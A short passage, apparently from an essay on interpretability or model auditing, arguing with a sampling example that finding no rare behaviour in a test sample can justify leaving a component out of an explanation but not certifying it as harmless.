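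Purpose also affects how much evidence someone needs before excluding a component. Suppose a component produces the behaviour on one input in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would contain no such input about 90% of the time. Finding nothing in such a sample may justify leaving the component out of an account of the usual algorithm, but it can't justify a promise that the component is harmless. Whether the component can produce the behaviour doesn't depend on the purpose, but an auditor needs stronger evidence because a mistake could do much more harm.
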